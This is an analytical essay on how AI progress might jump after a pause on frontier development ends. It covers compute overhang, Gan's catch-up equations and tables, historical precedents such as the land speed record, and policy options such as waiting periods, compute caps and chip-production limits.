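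Reassigning chips to training is much faster than building data centers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes a similar point about growth without a pause. Even if construction slows, developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the compute they have.

A company might not move all its chips back at once, since it would have to take them from paying customers. It could also rent more from other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta held many of the others, so only some of those would be available to rent.

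### How growing compute shortens the delay

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) offers a way to calculate how new chips affect the speed of AI research. In his scenario, AI takes 18 months without restrictions to go from being able to automate software engineering to surpassing top human experts in every field. Compute quadruples every year, but quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. New chips therefore double research speed every year, on top of what better AI researchers add.

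Gan treats the 18 months of work as a fixed amount of research that developers have to complete. They complete it faster if they start later, because they have more chips by then. For example, a company that permanently halves its research share finishes 4.1 months late, compared with 7.5 months late if compute did not grow.

For a complete halt of P months at the start of this period, the same reasoning gives the month T in which developers finish:

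2^(T/12) = 2^(P/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1

With a three-year pause, the right side is 8 + 2.83 − 1 = 9.83, so T is 39.6 months. In the 3.6 months after the pause ends, developers do work that would have taken 18 months without the pause.

| Length of the pause | Time to finish after the restart | Delay | Average speed, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.25 times |
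| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 1.6 times |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 22 months | 5 times |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months | 19 times |

All of these results lie between the resume and catch-up models. A longer pause preserves a larger share of its delay, from 40 percent for the six-month pause to 72 percent for the five-year one, but it is also followed by a much faster burst of progress. The five-year pause might appeal to someone who mainly wants more years before superintelligence, but the last row would alarm anyone who wants researchers to have time with each new model before the next one arrives.

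The size of the burst is very uncertain. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower. If a tenfold increase makes it about six times faster, the 64-fold growth in compute during a three-year pause would let developers do the 18 months of work in about three weeks instead of 3.6 months. Gan also leaves out any improvement in methods during the pause, which would make the burst faster still. But he assumes that companies keep doubling their compute every six months even while they are banned from building better models.

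### Why full catch-up is unlikely

Stein-Perlman's main objection to the catch-up model is that developers learn by doing. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the same company had completed one of 10²⁷ operations a year earlier. A company that resumes training after a pause with ten times as many chips has never run a job of that size and may waste time and compute finding out what breaks.

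His other reasons concern what a company gains from progress. Besides the revenue, investment and staff already discussed, these gains include data. AI Impacts points out that capable systems can generate useful training data and that widely used chatbots collect data on how people use them. A pause on new models reduces all of these gains, so developers restart with less than they would have had without it.

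A second AI Impacts post, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, argues that investors could return quickly once a ban ended, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to recruit. Students who expected the ban to last would have chosen other fields.

Chip progress may slow too, because AI companies are among the largest buyers of the chips they use. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls this "overhang decay". Producing in large volumes helps chipmakers improve and cut costs, so five years of weaker demand would slow chip improvement, while six months would make almost no difference. Calero adds that AI companies currently want more chips than they can get, so demand could fall a long way before factories had to cut production. He considers none of this certain.

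A shortage of chips could even push capabilities above the level they would have reached without it. Developers who cannot make their models bigger might look harder for efficient methods, and some of those methods might also work well at large scale once the shortage ended. Stein-Perlman doubted this in 2023, because he could not see why a company would have neglected methods it was already free to pursue. He also thought researchers discover some improvements only when they train at large scale.

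### What changes when AI does the research

Several of these obstacles are weaker than they were in 2023. When people did nearly all the research, a company that lost half its researchers during a pause would have needed years to rebuild. AI agents now do some of this work, and a company keeps the models it had when the pause began. Once the pause ends, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this labor is already valuable. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* notes that AI has taken over more research tasks from people with each recent model release.

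The third kind of overhang is more dangerous now that chips can run AI research agents as well as experiments. In 2023, moving chips from serving customers to research let human researchers run more experiments. Today, a company that raised research's share of its chips from 15 percent back to 64 percent could run 4.3 times as many research agents and 4.3 times as many experiments.

Revenue would probably hold up better as well, because companies could keep selling their existing models, which now bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. A company could therefore keep its data centers and much of its staff through a short pause, even if investors doubted its next model.

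However, AI systems that do research also make it harder to reach the level progress would have reached without a pause. Suppose a company would have built a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and used it to build something much better by 2030. After a pause from 2027 to 2030, it has neither system and must first build the AI researcher with its older models. To catch up completely, it would have to match progress that would have been speeding up for years. AI therefore makes a fast restart more likely without making full catch-up equally likely. The speed may be the bigger problem for safety, since a capability could arrive two years late and still leave researchers only weeks to study the models just before it.

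### Precedents for a jump

The best evidence against a large jump is how rarely other technologies have had one. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and faster growth then brought progress back toward it. It found one partial example, the land speed record.

The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and made little further progress until 1963. Then it rose very quickly for two years, because engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime and somebody first broke the record with one in 1963. But the record did not quite return to its old trend, and another pause followed. The case is a poor guide to AI. So few people built record-breaking cars that their absence did not affect engine development, and with more money at stake somebody would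 probably have tried a jet engine earlier.

Other cases fit less well. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then rejoined its trend, but the stall was technical, since the next generation needed three changes to work together. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper after 13 years of industrial progress. Advocates of lighter nuclear regulation hope to return to the building costs of the 1960s, but do not expect the far lower costs that the old trend would imply by now. In a later comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the writer considered the US Navy between the world wars. Its growth looked somewhat like catching up, but no other great power's navy grew that way, and the international situation probably determined the size of navies more than technology did.

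AI Impacts concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all, though it still considered a jump plausible. One commenter on AI Impacts argued that many technologies are held back mainly by research on the technology itself, which stops during a ban, while the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper. The search for past jumps is therefore strong evidence that they are rare in general, but weaker evidence about the unusual case in which the main input keeps improving and one industry can use almost any amount of it.

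A closer comparison would be an AI developer that was short of chips for years and then received plenty. Chinese companies have had the shortage but not yet the plenty. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If either Chinese company suddenly got ten times as many chips, its progress over the next year would show how quickly a developer can use extra compute to build more capable models.

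No case yet shows whether AI progress catches up after a restriction ends. The closest is Nvidia's H20 chip, which returned to China in July 2025 after a halt of about three months. Four months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which was trained with only about 5 percent more compute than January's DeepSeek-R1. Forecasters can learn almost nothing from this, because the halt was short, the H20 is better suited to running models than to training them, and Chinese companies could get other chips throughout. Any future case in China would also be an imperfect guide to a worldwide pause, because after a worldwide pause there would be no American leader to copy.

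### Ways to limit the jump

A sudden jump requires both that developers can catch up and that the limit disappears quickly, as Stein-Perlman pointed out. Governments can work on either condition. Gan's equations allow a rough comparison of several policies after a three-year pause:

| Policy | Time to finish after the restart | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| No limits after the pause | 3.6 months | 22 months |
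| 60-day waiting period stays in force | 5.7 months | 24 months |
| Nine-month waiting period stays in force | 8 months | 26 months |
| Compute doubles yearly during the pause, instead of every six months | 8.6 months | 27 months |
| No growth in compute during the pause | 18 months | 3 years |
| Very low cap on research compute after the pause | 18 months | 3 years |

With a nine-month waiting period, developers would have to do all the remaining work with the models they had during the pause, because every newer model would still be too new to use. The work would take more than twice as long as with no limits, but less than half the original 18 months. A waiting period alone would not limit the extra chips.

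A cap on compute can offset those chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a company that starts a year late can repeat its old progress exactly with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, because its total compute has quadrupled. After three years it would need only 0.8 percent. A government could therefore impose the resume model by legally capping compute at that level when the pause ends. If methods had also improved, the cap would have to be lower still. The difficulty is that after three years the company would have more than 60 times as much research capacity as it was allowed to use.

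Calero's gradually rising cap is a compromise. Raising the research share from 15 to 64 percent over three years would mean increasing it by about 4 percent a month. If the company's total compute grew 2.8-fold a year, its research compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is fast but much safer than a 4.3-fold jump in one day. Calero also suggests keeping a slowly rising cap until progress reaches physical limits, such as delays in sending data between chips, so that lifting the cap would no longer cause a dangerous jump.

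Halting chip production addresses the cause of catch-up directly, but it is the most disruptive option. Calero rejects restrictions on chip factories because they would also affect ordinary uses of AI and other computing. A partial slowdown would be less disruptive and still help. In the table, halving the growth rate of compute during the pause lengthens the restart slightly more than a nine-month waiting period does.

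Fewer chips would also help the pause last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a rival that is six months behind when two countries agree to stop. If the rival cheated at once, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years later, with more chips, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have much less time to notice and respond. In this example, the agreement is worth keeping for both countries for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both periods are shorter than the three-year pause in the table. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but it is hard to dispute that cheating becomes quicker and more tempting as unused compute builds up.

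The best policy therefore depends partly on how the pause ends. A low cap or a waiting period limits the jump only while governments enforce it. If an agreement collapses because one side has cheated, both countries will probably drop those rules and use every chip they have. A freeze on chip production would still slow them down, because the missing chips would take time to build.
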